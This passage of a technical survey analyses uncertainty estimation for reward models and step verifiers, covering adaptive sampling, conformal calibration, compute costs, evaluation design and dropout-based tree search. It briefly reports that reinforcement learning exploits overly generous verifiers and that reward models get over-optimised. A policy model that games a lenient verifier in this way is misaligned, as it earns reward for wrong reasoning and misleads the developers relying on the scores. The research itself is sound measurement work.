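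On AIME, the adaptive method can save few samples, and accuracy falls for three policies even though they use almost the whole budget. For R1-Qwen-7B, it drops by 8.7 points with 96% of the samples. Leaving out the other 4% is very unlikely to cause such a large drop. Chance is a more likely explanation, since one AIME question is worth 1.7 points and the 64-sample figures appear to come from single runs, while the adaptive figures average 100 trials. The 7-point gain for Qwen-2.5-7B may also be due to chance.

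Qiao and colleagues later tried the rule with at most 16 samples on problems that include images. Compared with always using 16 samples, the rule lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points for BayesianPRM and by less than 0.1 points for a standard PRM.

The rule also works inside beam search. With $K$ prefixes in the beam, each needs only $N/K$ continuations, where $N$ is set by the lowest corrected score in the beam. In Park and colleagues' tests, R1-Llama-8B reached 85.4% on MATH500 with the rule, using 40% of the usual generations, compared with 70.2% for ordinary beam search. Each result comes from a single run, and the search scored prefixes only every five steps. Ordinary beam search was also barely better than a single attempt by the same model (67.3%), so the gain may reflect a poor baseline.

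Using one quantile ignores the rest of the predicted distribution. Ma and colleagues instead average the chance of at least one success over all the quantiles and sample until the average reaches $C$. Suppose $p$ is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.9. The formula applied to the mean, 0.46, gives 8 samples, but these contain a correct answer only 57% of the time. Averaging over the two values gives 194. (BetaPRM's allocation rule, by contrast, decides whether to continue after it has scored some complete solutions.)

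### Conformal guarantees and exchangeability

The network's 10% output is a 10% quantile only if the network has learned it well. Conformal prediction adds a margin that makes the bound hold even when it hasn't. In the one-sided version that Park and colleagues describe, the developer fits the quantile output $\hat q$ on half of the data and computes the error $E_i = \hat q(c_i) - \tilde p_i$ for every prefix $c_i$ in the other half. With 99 such prefixes and a target of 90%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If the margin is 0.15, a lower bound of 0.45 becomes 0.30. A new prefix's success rate will be at or above its adjusted bound at least 90% of the time.

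From this, Park and colleagues prove that adaptive sampling finds a correct answer with probability at least $C(1-\tilde\beta)$, where $\tilde\beta$ is the rate at which the bound fails. For $C = 0.99$ and $\tilde\beta = 0.1$, the guaranteed probability is 89%. The proof assumes unlimited samples and a verifier that always recognises a correct answer. In the experiments, most AIME questions reached the cap of 64 samples. The experiments also used the 10% output without a margin, so $\tilde\beta$ may be larger than 0.1.

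The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely in any order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but prefixes pooled from the same solutions are not, because they resemble each other more than they resemble a prefix from a new question. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by treating each complete solution as one example.

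Their method, CROP, keeps the steps of a solution up to the first one whose estimated risk of error exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. It uses the highest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of calibration solutions with an error among the kept steps}}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration solutions. With 99 solutions and $\alpha = 0.05$, at most four may fail. A new exchangeable solution then has an error among its kept steps with probability at most 5%, however bad the verifier is. A bad verifier shows up in how little the method keeps. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it kept 82% of each solution on average with the Qwen PRM's scores and 27% with random ones.

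The 5% is an average over solutions, so some groups of solutions can have a higher risk. The error rate was 9.7% for solutions with ten or more steps when Cheung and colleagues pooled the results on GSM8K and a set of arithmetic problems, and 7.3% for the hardest arithmetic problems. A developer who knows such groups in advance can calibrate each separately, given enough labelled solutions.

Unfamiliar inputs break exchangeability. When Cheung and colleagues trained the risk score and set the threshold on arithmetic and applied both to GSM8K, the error rate was 14.8%, nearly three times the target. From GSM8K to arithmetic it was 5.1%, but the method did not guarantee that result. Reweighting the calibration examples to resemble the new inputs does not fully restore the guarantee. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026)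 notes that exact finite-sample guarantees are generally unattainable when the shift between two sources has to be estimated.

Best-of-N also causes a distribution shift, because the answer with the highest of 64 scores is not a typical draw from the policy. If a system acts only on selected answers, its calibration examples should go through the same selection. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) applies this principle to a scorer that updates its weights while the model reasons, calibrating the whole procedure, including the updates and the stopping rule. Reinforcement learning is harder to handle this way because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes, reward model scores drift as the policy improves, which invalidates a correction fitted at an earlier checkpoint.

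## Comparing the methods for quality and compute cost

A developer who corrects a PRM with held-out rollouts must generate new ones each time the policy changes. An ensemble of full verifiers doesn't need these rollouts, but it uses more compute to score each answer. Comparing the methods therefore requires counting training runs, memory, forward passes per score, and rollouts used for labels.

Most of these compute figures come from the estimate that a model with $P$ parameters needs about $2PT$ floating-point operations (FLOPs) to process $T$ tokens. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses this estimate for inference. Training all the model's weights on $T$ tokens takes about $6PT$ FLOPs, because training also needs a backward pass to compute gradients.

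Generating rollouts can take more compute than training the verifier. For a training solution with 20 steps of 50 tokens each, eight rollouts per step, averaging just under half the solution's length, require the policy to generate about 76,000 tokens, which takes $152{,}000P$ FLOPs. Training a verifier of the same size once on that solution takes $6{,}000P$, about one twenty-fifth as much. The members of an ensemble can share the labels, so training five verifiers instead of one raises the total by only about 15%. However, scoring every answer with five separate verifiers takes five times as much compute as scoring it with one.

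### The cost of each method

The table gives compute requirements as multiples of those for one ordinary verifier. The values in the design columns follow from how each method works, and the measured columns give running times from experiments. A dash means no measurement is available.

| Method | Training, by design | Scoring, by design | Training, measured | Scoring, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
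| Full ensemble, five members | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| Adapter ensemble, three members | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Several heads on one network | about 1 | about 1 | 1.08 | – |
| Bayesian linear head | just over 1 | about 1 | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| Laplace over adapters | just over 1 | about 2 | 1.12 | 4.4 |
| Dropout, four passes | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four samples | just over 1 | up to 4 | 1.23 | 2.8 |
| Beta output | about 1 | about 1 | – | – |
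| Ten written judgements | 0 if only prompted | 11 to 61 | – | – |

The multi-head figure comes from *POETS* (2026), which trains an ensemble of policies on a shared network, with 16 members by default. Its performance stopped improving beyond eight members. The other measurements come from Lin and colleagues, who compared methods against ordinary adapter training on Winogrande, the commonsense test. None of these experiments used a verifier, so the figures are only a guide.

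Some of the measured multiples would probably be lower for a verifier. Laplace over adapters needs a gradient for each output, and a verifier has only one output, while a question-answering model has several. A Bayesian linear head on a verifier adds one small matrix product per score, which should take far less than the extra 90% in the table. Dropout's design doesn't explain its fourfold training time, because Samplawski and colleagues trained their dropout model in much the same way as an ordinary adapter.

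Training Bayesian-LoRA, Lin and colleagues' variational adapter, took 1.229 times as long as training an ordinary adapter and used 1.003 times the peak memory. Scoring took 1.516 times as long with two samples and 2.790 times as long with four. If the time keeps rising at that rate, ten samples would take about 6.6 times as long. Merging the average adapter into the model's weights removes the extra scoring time but also the uncertainty estimate.

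Memory use depends on the implementation. Lin and colleagues report that an ensemble of three adapters needs three times the peak training memory of a single adapter, but training them one after another needs no more memory than training one. At inference, Samplawski and colleagues found nearly the same peak memory for all methods except Laplace-LoRA, because the others computed their samples in sequence. Laplace-LoRA needed much more, and its memory use grew steeply with model size. Lin and colleagues' figure of 1.004 for Laplace-LoRA is for training, so it doesn't contradict this result.

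Ensemble members can also share only the lower layers, which is a middle option between separate heads and separate models. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* calculates the compute for two seven-billion-parameter PRMs that share the first 24 of 28 layers. The shared layers hold six billion parameters and each branch adds one billion, so scoring takes as much compute as an eight-billion-parameter model. The two branches predict different things, but five ensemble members built the same way would take as much compute as an 11-billion-parameter model, or 1.6 times as much as one PRM.

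### A budget for sixteen candidates

Suppose a policy has written 16 solutions, each with 20 steps of 50 tokens, and every verifier has seven billion parameters. A PRM reads each solution once and gives a score at the end of each step, so it produces all 320 step scores in 16 passes. Suppose also that the written judge uses 300 tokens to judge one step and 1,000 to judge a whole solution, and that it reads each solution only once and stores the result.

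| Verifier | Tokens processed | FLOPs | Multiple of one PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PRM | 16,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| Five heads on one PRM | 16,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.00001 |
| Five full PRMs | 80,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 5 |
| Judge, ten judgements per solution | 176,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 11 |
| Judge, ten judgements per step | 976,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 61 |

Writing the 16 solutions with a seven-billion-parameter policy also takes 2.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, so generating them and scoring them with five PRMs takes as much compute as generating 48 solutions and scoring them with one. Using the judge becomes practical if it is applied only to a shortlist. One PRM pass over all 16 solutions, followed by ten judgements of each of the top two, takes 2.4 times as much compute as the PRM pass alone.

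FLOPs understate how much longer it takes to write judgements than to score solutions, because a model reads many tokens in parallel but writes them one at a time. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan et al., 2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer with a 32-billion-parameter judge on solutions to competition problems. Writing one judgement for each of 32 solutions took 76 times as many FLOPs as scoring them. The judge's size accounts for a factor of about 21, and longer texts account for most of the rest. With two judgements per solution, the judge took 3,424 seconds on one GPU, about 2,000 times as long as the scorer's 1.66 seconds.

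With limited compute, the scorer was also the better choice, provided its scores were combined with a vote. On the 2025 AIME problems, picking the solution the scorer rated highest out of 32 gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote and 68.8% for adding up the scores of all solutions with the same answer. Such combinations were more accurate than the written judge at its most efficient setting, two judgements per solution, up to a total of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per problem, including the compute for generating the solutions. With more compute, the judge was more accurate. Montgomery and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the comparison does not show which method better predicts its own mistakes.

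### Calibration for the price

Lin and colleagues also measured calibration, which can be compared with each method's compute use. The table shows each method's calibration error, averaged separately over six sets of questions that resemble the training data and four subjects that do not. To test the four subjects, they trained adapters on elementary science questions and evaluated them on computer science, engineering, law and health.

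| Method | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 18.0% | 35.5% |
| Dropout | 17.3% | 35.0% |
| Laplace, last layer only | 5.4% | 34.3% |
| BLoB, ten samples | 5.1% | 19.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 6.4% | 18.2% |
| Laplace over adapters | 4.8% | 17.2% |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four samples | 5.0% | 15.2% |

Temperature scaling achieves most of the improvement in both columns and adds almost no compute to scoring. Bayesian-LoRA is three points better on unfamiliar subjects but takes 2.8 times as long to score. That lead is smaller than the variation in temperature scaling's results between training seeds, which was about five points in each subject. Samplawski and colleagues recommend temperature scaling to anyone who mainly needs a well-calibrated classifier. Temperature scaling does not help find the verifier's mistakes, so that task requires a method that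 uses more compute.

The two Laplace rows give some evidence of how much it helps to estimate uncertainty in deeper layers. On familiar questions, the last-layer version is nearly as good as the version over all adapters. On unfamiliar subjects, it is hardly better than an ordinary adapter, while the full version halves the error. We would expect this pattern from feature collapse, but the full version's error could also be smaller because it is less confident everywhere.

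### The comparison in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison of these methods on reward models. It covers a 20-head ensemble, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, a Bayesian linear head and Monte Carlo dropout with 20 masks. The dropout version fine-tunes a language model on the preferences, without a reward head, and derives each reward from how much more probable an answer is under the tuned model than under the original.

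The reward models start either from Qwen3, a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that Skywork had already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The adapter ensemble and dropout are run only on models with up to four billion parameters because of their compute needs. For each method, the models are trained on three sets of comparisons in turn: UltraFeedback with 62,000, Skywork's own with 77,000 and Tulu 3 with 273,000. They are tested on RewardBench.

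Each answer gets an interval $r \pm \beta u$ around its score. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. The confident-true rate, CT, is the share of all pairs that the model ranks correctly and confidently, and the confident-false rate, CF, is the share it ranks wrongly and confidently. With $w$ for the share of pairs ranked correctly, the ranking score is

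$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{CT}}{w + \alpha(1-w)} - \frac{\mathrm{CF}}{(1-w) + \alpha w}, \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the score depends only on how confidence differs between right and wrong predictions. At $\alpha = 1$ it is CT minus CF, and accuracy affects it much more. The chosen value of 0.2 is a compromise, but accuracy still has a large effect, as three invented reward models show.

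| Reward model | Accuracy | CT | CF | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative intervals | 80% | 40% | 2% | 0.42 |
| Intervals of zero width | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Intervals of zero width | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.62 |

The top model is confident in half of its correct predictions and only a tenth of its wrong ones, so its confidence helps distinguish the two. Yet it performs only slightly better than an equally accurate model with no uncertainty estimates, and clearly worse than a more accurate one. *RewardUQ* also requires small calibration errors when it selects hyperparameters, but a well-calibrated model with zero-width intervals would meet that requirement.

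The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but scored lower than the multi-head ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Models that started from Skywork-Reward-V2 consistently ranked more pairs correctly and had higher confident-true rates, and this advantage was largest for the Bayesian head. Because the ranking score strongly rewards accuracy, these results are good evidence about how to build an accurate reward model but weaker evidence about how to estimate uncertainty well.

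The ranking score improved less and less as models grew. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, because the confident-false rate fell more slowly with size than the confident-true rate rose. The score's formula probably adds to the effect by penalizing the same rate of confident mistakes more in a more accurate model. A confident-false rate of 5% lowers the score by 0.14 points at 80% accuracy and by 0.18 at 90%. Calibration errors mostly stayed below 0.10. The clearest failure was the multi-head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the bounds on the preference probabilities suddenly became much less reliable, possibly because of overfitting.

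The intervals also depend on $\beta$, which *RewardUQ* set to 0.5 for the Bayesian head and 2 for the multi-head ensemble and dropout. A different $\beta$ would change the confident-true and confident-false rates without changing how each method ranks answers by uncertainty. AUROC for detecting mistakes would avoid this problem.

RewardBench differs from the training data but was not built to be unfamiliar to these models, so the Bayesian head's good results do not contradict the failure of last-layer Laplace on Lin and colleagues' unfamiliar subjects. *RewardUQ* also leaves out step scoring, best-of-N and reinforcement learning. It omits the downstream uses deliberately, to study the estimates separately from the training that would use them.

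### Choosing by access and budget

A developer using a closed model can only work with its outputs. Starting with the model's stated confidence takes the least compute. Sampling ten judgements is practical for a shortlist or occasional checks, but rarely for every step of every candidate.

A developer who downloads a trained PRM has more options. Dropout needs no training data, but the results so far give little reason to trust it. If the developer can generate rollouts, they can fit a correction to them, which adds little compute per score and adapts the PRM to the policy in use. With a few thousand labelled examples, they can also train several heads on the frozen network or fit a Bayesian linear head.

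A developer who trains the verifier should start from a model already trained for scoring and add heads with random priors, since the heads require almost no extra compute. Heads can also save training time. The three-headed model of Ahmed and colleagues prevented over-optimisation after one epoch of training, while three separate reward models trained for one epoch each did not. If the labels come from rollouts and the developer has kept the counts, a Beta output adds equally little compute. Laplace-LoRA or Bayesian-LoRA makes sense when training data are scarce and the system can tolerate two to five times the scoring time.

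### One larger verifier or several smaller ones

Scoring with five PRMs of seven billion parameters each takes slightly more compute than scoring with one of 32 billion. If only accuracy matters, the larger model is usually the better choice. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) lists results for Skywork's reward models on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Averaged over four categories, accuracy is 62.3% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 67.8% for the one with 1.7 billion. Three of the smaller models take about as much compute per score as the larger one, so combining them would have to raise accuracy by more than five points to match it. Combining weak verdicts can even do harm. In the same paper, a majority vote over four ways of prompting small models as judges reached 20.4%, compared with 34.5% for the best of the four on its own.

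Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied this trade-off for language models. Averaging the members' predictions lowers their loss by an amount that depends on how much they disagree. The ensemble therefore wins if

$$\text{reduction from averaging} > \text{members' mean loss} - \text{larger model's loss}.$$

For example, if the members have a mean loss of 0.50 and averaging lowers it by 0.02, the ensemble beats any larger model with a loss above 0.48. Most ensembles in the experiments did worse than a single model with the same total number of parameters or the same training compute, though the gap generally narrowed as models grew. Some ensembles beat the single model on specialised texts such as chess games and formal proofs, where members disagreed several times as much.

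Limited data also favours ensembles. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) fixed the amount of training text and extrapolated to unlimited compute. The loss levelled off at 3.43 when a single model was made larger, and at 3.34 when more 300-million-parameter models were added to an ensemble. An ensemble of three was enough to get below 3.43. Verifiers are often trained on few labels, so a similar effect is plausible for them.

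Every member of these ensembles was trained from scratch, but the members of a verifier ensemble usually share their pretraining. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a curve to their results, which implies that sharing half of the training removes about 63% of the disagreement between members. In one comparison, members shared the first five eighths of their training, which would leave about 30% of the disagreement between independent models, according to the curve. Pairs that differed only in their LoRA adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as those members, or roughly 8% to 15% as much as independent models. Training the members to disagree more did not help, because each became less accurate and the gain from averaging largely disappeared.

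Five verifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model are therefore a poor use of compute, since they take five times as much to run and lose most of the diversity that would justify it. A larger verifier with several heads or a Bayesian linear head takes about the same compute, is probably more accurate and still gives an uncertainty estimate, although that estimate misses errors in the shared features. If those errors are the main concern, a developer can build the ensemble from different pretrained models, which may already be available and so need only fine-tuning. None of these studies compares the two designs for verifiers at equal compute, so the evidence for choosing between them still comes mainly from language models.

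## Testing whether uncertainty predicts errors on unfamiliar inputs

Developers usually want an uncertainty estimate to help most on unfamiliar inputs, where verifiers make the most mistakes. Two findings could suggest that it does. The estimate may be higher on average for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones (novelty detection), or it may be higher for wrong scores than for right ones among the unfamiliar inputs (error detection). Papers often demonstrate novelty detection and conclude that the estimate finds mistakes, but an estimate can do one without the other.

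Suppose a PRM judges 1,000 familiar steps and gets 10% wrong, then judges 1,000 unfamiliar steps and gets 40% wrong. Its uncertainty is 0.1 for every familiar step and 0.3 for every unfamiliar one. Unfamiliar steps account for 80% of the 500 mistakes, and familiar steps account for 60% of the 1,500 correct judgements. If we pair a random mistake with a random correct judgement, the mistake has the higher uncertainty in $0.8 \times 0.6 = 48\%$ of pairs, and the two are equal in $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 44\%$. Counting ties as half, the pooled AUROC is 0.70. Within each set, the AUROC is 0.5 because every step has the same uncertainty.

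Discarding the most uncertain steps overstates the estimate's quality just as much. Removing the more uncertain half lowers the error rate from 25% to 10%, but only because that half is the whole unfamiliar set. The pooled AUROC can even be above 0.5 when the estimate tends to assign lower uncertainty to errors than to correct steps within each set. If every unfamiliar step still has a higher uncertainty than every familiar one, but the AUROC within each set is 0.4, the pooled AUROC is $0.48 + 0.44 \times 0.4 = 0.66$.

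Novelty detection is enough for a system that can send every unfamiliar question to a person. It helps little in best-of-N or beam search, where the candidates all answer the same question and are often equally unfamiliar. There, the uncertainty estimate has to distinguish right scores from wrong ones among those candidates.

### Building the test sets

A developer must first define a mistake, and the definition depends on what the score estimates. A reward model makes a mistake when it ranks a pair against the human choice, and a step verifier makes one when it gives the wrong verdict on a step. A PRM that predicts success probability has some error on every prefix, so the developer should use the rank correlation between uncertainty and squared error instead of AUROC.

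Each unfamiliar set should differ from the familiar one in only one way. Moving from school algebra solved by a Qwen model to competition geometry solved by a Llama model changes the subject, the difficulty and the policy, so a rise in uncertainty could come from any of them.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Questions and content of the answers | Paraphrased or translated answers |
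| Subject | Difficulty and policy | History instead of mathematics |
| Difficulty | Subject and policy | Competition problems instead of school problems |
| Policy | Questions | Solutions from another model family |
| Optimisation pressure | Questions and policy | The top-scoring answer out of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 |

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that a PRM trained on mathematics generalises to physics and chemistry but performs much worse in psychology and history.

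*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests two kinds of reward model separately on changes of wording and changes of subject. An explicit reward model applies a linear head to the embedding, while an implicit one computes the reward from the tuned language model's probabilities. The researchers trained both kinds on the same comparisons, starting from the same six language models. The explicit models were usually more accurate when the test answers were paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, but the implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

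In a smaller experiment, explicit and implicit reward models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. Both ranked the original answers perfectly, but on paraphrases the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100% while the implicit models' accuracy fell to 2%. The dropout method in *RewardUQ* measures the uncertainty of an implicit reward, so a developer using it should test it on paraphrases in particular.

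Testing a change of policy requires the new model to generate the prefixes as well as their continuations. If it only continues the old prefixes, the verifier receives the same input, so its uncertainty doesn't change.

The developer can vary optimisation pressure by sampling 256 answers per question once, then finding which answer would score highest at each smaller sample size $N$. At large $N$, nearly all the selected answers have high scores, so the errors in those scores are mostly overestimates.

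### Labels, measures and the free baseline

The test labels should come from a different source than the training labels. If both come from rollouts, a flawed step that usually leads to the right answer is labeled correct in both, and the test counts the verifier's mistake as a success. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) describes a suitable design that records whether the final answer is right and, separately, has human raters, who can use arithmetic checkers and run code, rate how valid the steps are.

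The developer then computes the AUROC within each set and, for a verifier that will choose among answers, within each question. AUROC does not depend on the error rate, and neither does the *RewardUQ* ranking score at $\alpha = 0$. Measures that do, such as the area under the precision–recall curve, are hard to compare between a set with 10% mistakes and one with 40%.

Small sets give unreliable results. For an uninformative estimate, the standard error of the AUROC is about

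$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}},$$

where $n_1$ is the number of mistakes and $n_0$ the number of correct judgements. With 40 mistakes among 200 steps it is 0.05, so an AUROC of 0.58 could easily be chance. With 400 mistakes among 1,000 steps it is 0.02. Steps from one solution resemble each other, so the true standard error is usually larger, and resampling whole questions gives a better estimate of it.

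It also helps to calculate the AUROC separately for approved and rejected steps. A verifier that mostly raises false alarms can have a good overall AUROC even if its uncertainty is useless for finding the errors it missed. The direction of errors can also matter for training. In small experiments on tasks where a program could determine the correct reasoning exactly, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that training exploited verifiers that were too generous, while verifiers that were too strict only weakened the training signal. The paper recommends measuring a verifier's selection error before training against it, because selection error predicted the outcome and accuracy did not.

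Any uncertainty estimate should predict errors better than a baseline that needs no extra computation. If a verifier gives a probability $p$ that a step is correct and approves the step when $p > 0.5$, the baseline can be $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. If the verifier uses another threshold $t$, the baseline is how close $p$ is to $t$. For a reward model, $p$ is the predicted probability that one answer is preferred to another.

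An ensemble or dropout estimate can match this baseline without adding information. If $p = \sigma(z)$ and the raw output $z$ varies slightly between members or passes, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx \big[p(1-p)\big]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z).$$

The same variation in $z$ produces almost eight times as much variance in $p$ when $p$ is near 0.5 as when it is near 0.9. An unfamiliar set whose scores lie closer to 0.5 will therefore have a higher variance in $p$ even if the members disagree no more about $z$.

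To test whether an uncertainty estimate adds information beyond the score, the developer can compare steps with nearly the same score. Suppose an unfamiliar set has 300 steps scored around 0.9, of which 90 are wrong. The estimate adds information if the more uncertain half contains 65 of the errors, but not if it contains 45, the number expected by chance. To make the same comparison across all scores, the developer can fit one logistic regression that predicts errors from the score alone and another that also uses the uncertainty, then test both on questions not used for fitting.

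The last step is to read the mistakes with the lowest estimated uncertainty to find out why their estimates were so low, since a summary measure only gives the number of such mistakes.

### An early test on reward models

Gleave and Irving tested error detection directly in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Each human comparison records only one choice, so the true preference probability is unknown. They therefore trained a reward model on all their human comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then used this oracle to label a subset of the data, sampling each label from its predicted probabilities, and trained the ensembles on those labels.

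For each comparison, they measured the variance of the ensemble members' predictions and the error of the ensemble's prediction, defined as its KL divergence from the oracle's. The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. If the two quantities are jointly normal after rescaling, the comparison with the higher variance in a random pair also has the larger error 58% of the time at a correlation of 0.25 and 62% at 0.36. A random guess would be right 50% of the time.

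The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. In a separate experiment, Gleave and Irving repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and requested a human label for the one the ensemble members disagreed about most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. They attribute this lack of improvement largely to the ensemble's poor uncertainty estimates.

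Gleave and Irving speculate that ensembles of thousands might be good enough. But with 42 members, the standard error of the measured spread is only about 11%, so noise in that measurement explains little of the weak correlation. Adding more members of the same kind would remove the remaining noise but not the errors the members share. Their other suggestion, to start the members from different pretrained models, addresses those shared errors.

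The reward models were also about as accurate on the unfamiliar set as on the familiar one. They learned from summaries of Reddit posts, and the unfamiliar set consisted of 2,284 comparisons of news summaries. The 417-million-parameter model agreed with human choices on 61.8% of the Reddit comparisons and 61.4% of the news comparisons. The 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed on 64.8% and 65.9%, respectively. Text from a new source does not necessarily lead to more mistakes, so a developer should check that accuracy falls on the unfamiliar set before using it to test the uncertainty estimates.

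These models are tiny by current standards, and the oracle was also a learned reward model, so it could make the same mistakes as the ensemble. The design is still useful because it measures whether uncertainty is higher where error is higher within one set of inputs. Few later studies of verifiers measure this when the subject or policy changes.

### Dropout variance across verifiers and policies

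Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, tested dropout on PRMs. They paired each of two PRMs (Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) with each of two policies (Llemma-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B). Each pair searched for solutions to 50 MATH500 questions, with a beam of four prefixes and ten runs per pair. They recorded how often the final answer was right and how much the PRM's scores varied with dropout on.

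The variance was much higher when the policy's solutions differed from the PRM's training data, and Song and colleagues report that it was strongly correlated with the loss of accuracy. This is evidence that the variance detects unfamiliar inputs, but it comes from only four pairs. Final accuracy also depends on how good the policy is, so it does not isolate the PRM's mistakes. The experiment includes no AUROC for individual steps and no comparison with $p(1-p)$.

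One example does suggest that dropout can add information. The PRM gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct one. The baseline $p(1-p)$ is therefore lower for the wrong step (0.13) than for the correct one (0.18), when it should be higher. The dropout variance was higher for the wrong step (0.032) than for the correct one (0.001). However, Song and colleagues chose this case as one of a few illustrations, so it does not show how often dropout would help.

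Their search method uses the variance to decide which prefixes get extra PRM passes. It scores each prefix seven times with dropout and treats the prefix as unfamiliar if the variance exceeds 0.003. (The formula uses the standard deviation, but 0.003 only makes sense for the variance, since even the reliable step above has a standard deviation of 0.03.) An unfamiliar prefix gets more passes if its score plus a bonus comes within 0.04 of the best familiar prefix's score. The method then divides the new continuations among all prefixes according to their average scores.

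This last step does not penalize high variance. If further passes leave the averages at 0.85 and 0.76, the wrong step still gets 61% of the continuations when only these two compete. Averaging corrects a score that was high by chance under a few dropout masks, but not one that is too high under nearly all of them.

### The regret theorem

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for using uncertainty. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a search step includes an unfamiliar candidate, $\rho$ the minimum probability of choosing wrongly when it does, and $\Delta$ the minimum loss in success probability from a wrong choice. A search that relies on single scores loses at least $T\varepsilon\rho\Delta$ over $T$ steps, so the minimum loss grows in proportion to the length of the search.

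Their alternative averages $K_t$ scores at step $t$, each from different plausible PRM parameters, and adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t / K_t}$. The theorem bounds its loss by a constant plus

$$\sqrt{8}\;\varepsilon\,\sum_{t=2}^{T} \big(\ln(t)/K_t\big)^{1/2}.$$

If $K_t$ grows in proportion to $t$, this bound grows roughly like $\sqrt{T \ln T}$, which is slower than $T$.

The bonus is the same for every candidate at a given step, so adding it to the averages does not change which candidate is chosen. The improvement comes from averaging more scores, and the theorem would give the same result for a search that never compared the candidates' uncertainties.

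It also assumes that the average over plausible parameters equals the true reward. This assumption excludes errors shared across ensemble members or dropout passes, which matter most here. Suppose a wrong step has a true value of 0.3 and an average score of 0.85, while the right step's true value and average score are both 0.76. More passes make the search more likely to choose the wrong step. If such cases occur at a constant rate, the loss again grows in proportion to $T$.

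The bound gives little information at realistic lengths, even if the assumption holds. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 20 steps and $K_t = t$, the sum alone allows a loss of 2.6, although a success probability cannot fall by more than 1. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the guaranteed loss of the ordinary search is only 0.1. The theorem compares growth rates, and these numbers do not show that the uncertainty-aware search does better on a 20-step solution.

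### What the search results add

Song and colleagues tested their search method on 15 pairs of policy and PRM with 4 to 256 candidates, and its average accuracy was higher than that of the best earlier method, DORA. With fixed settings, it averaged 70.6% on MATH-500, compared with 68.8% for DORA, and 15.9% on the 2024 AIME exam, compared with 13.6%. A version that learns to adjust its settings during the search reached 72.4% and 17.4%. The paper's text gives 73.7% for this version on MATH-500, but the 15 listed results average 72.4%. The comparison counted the compute for dropout, treating 18 PRM passes as equal to generating one reasoning step.

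Removing the uncertainty estimate from the fixed version lowered accuracy in all six comparisons.

| Policy | PRM | MATH-500, without | MATH-500, with | AIME, without | AIME, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 85.6% | 87.7% | 18.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math-Shepherd | 80.4% | 84.7% | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math-Shepherd | 57.7% | 64.5% | 16.0% | 19.6% |

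The version without uncertainty scores each prefix only once, so removing the uncertainty estimate also removes the averaging over at least seven passes. Averaging could account for some or all of the gain. A better control would give every prefix the same number of dropout passes, use the same total compute as the full method, and ignore the variance. If this control did as well, the variance would not have helped identify unreliable scores.

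Song and colleagues chose dropout rates by search accuracy, and the best were about 0.10 for the Qwen PRM and 0.07 for Math-Shepherd. Because of this, the resulting variances may not measure error well. A developer with labelled steps could instead choose the rate that gives the best AUROC on some unfamiliar sets and keep others for the final test.

### How verifiers fail in new domains

Step-verification benchmarks show which verifier mistakes an uncertainty estimate would have to flag. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests verifiers on solutions to open-ended frontier mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct steps and the percentage of wrong steps that three 2025 models approved.

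| Verifier | Correct steps approved | Wrong steps approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% |

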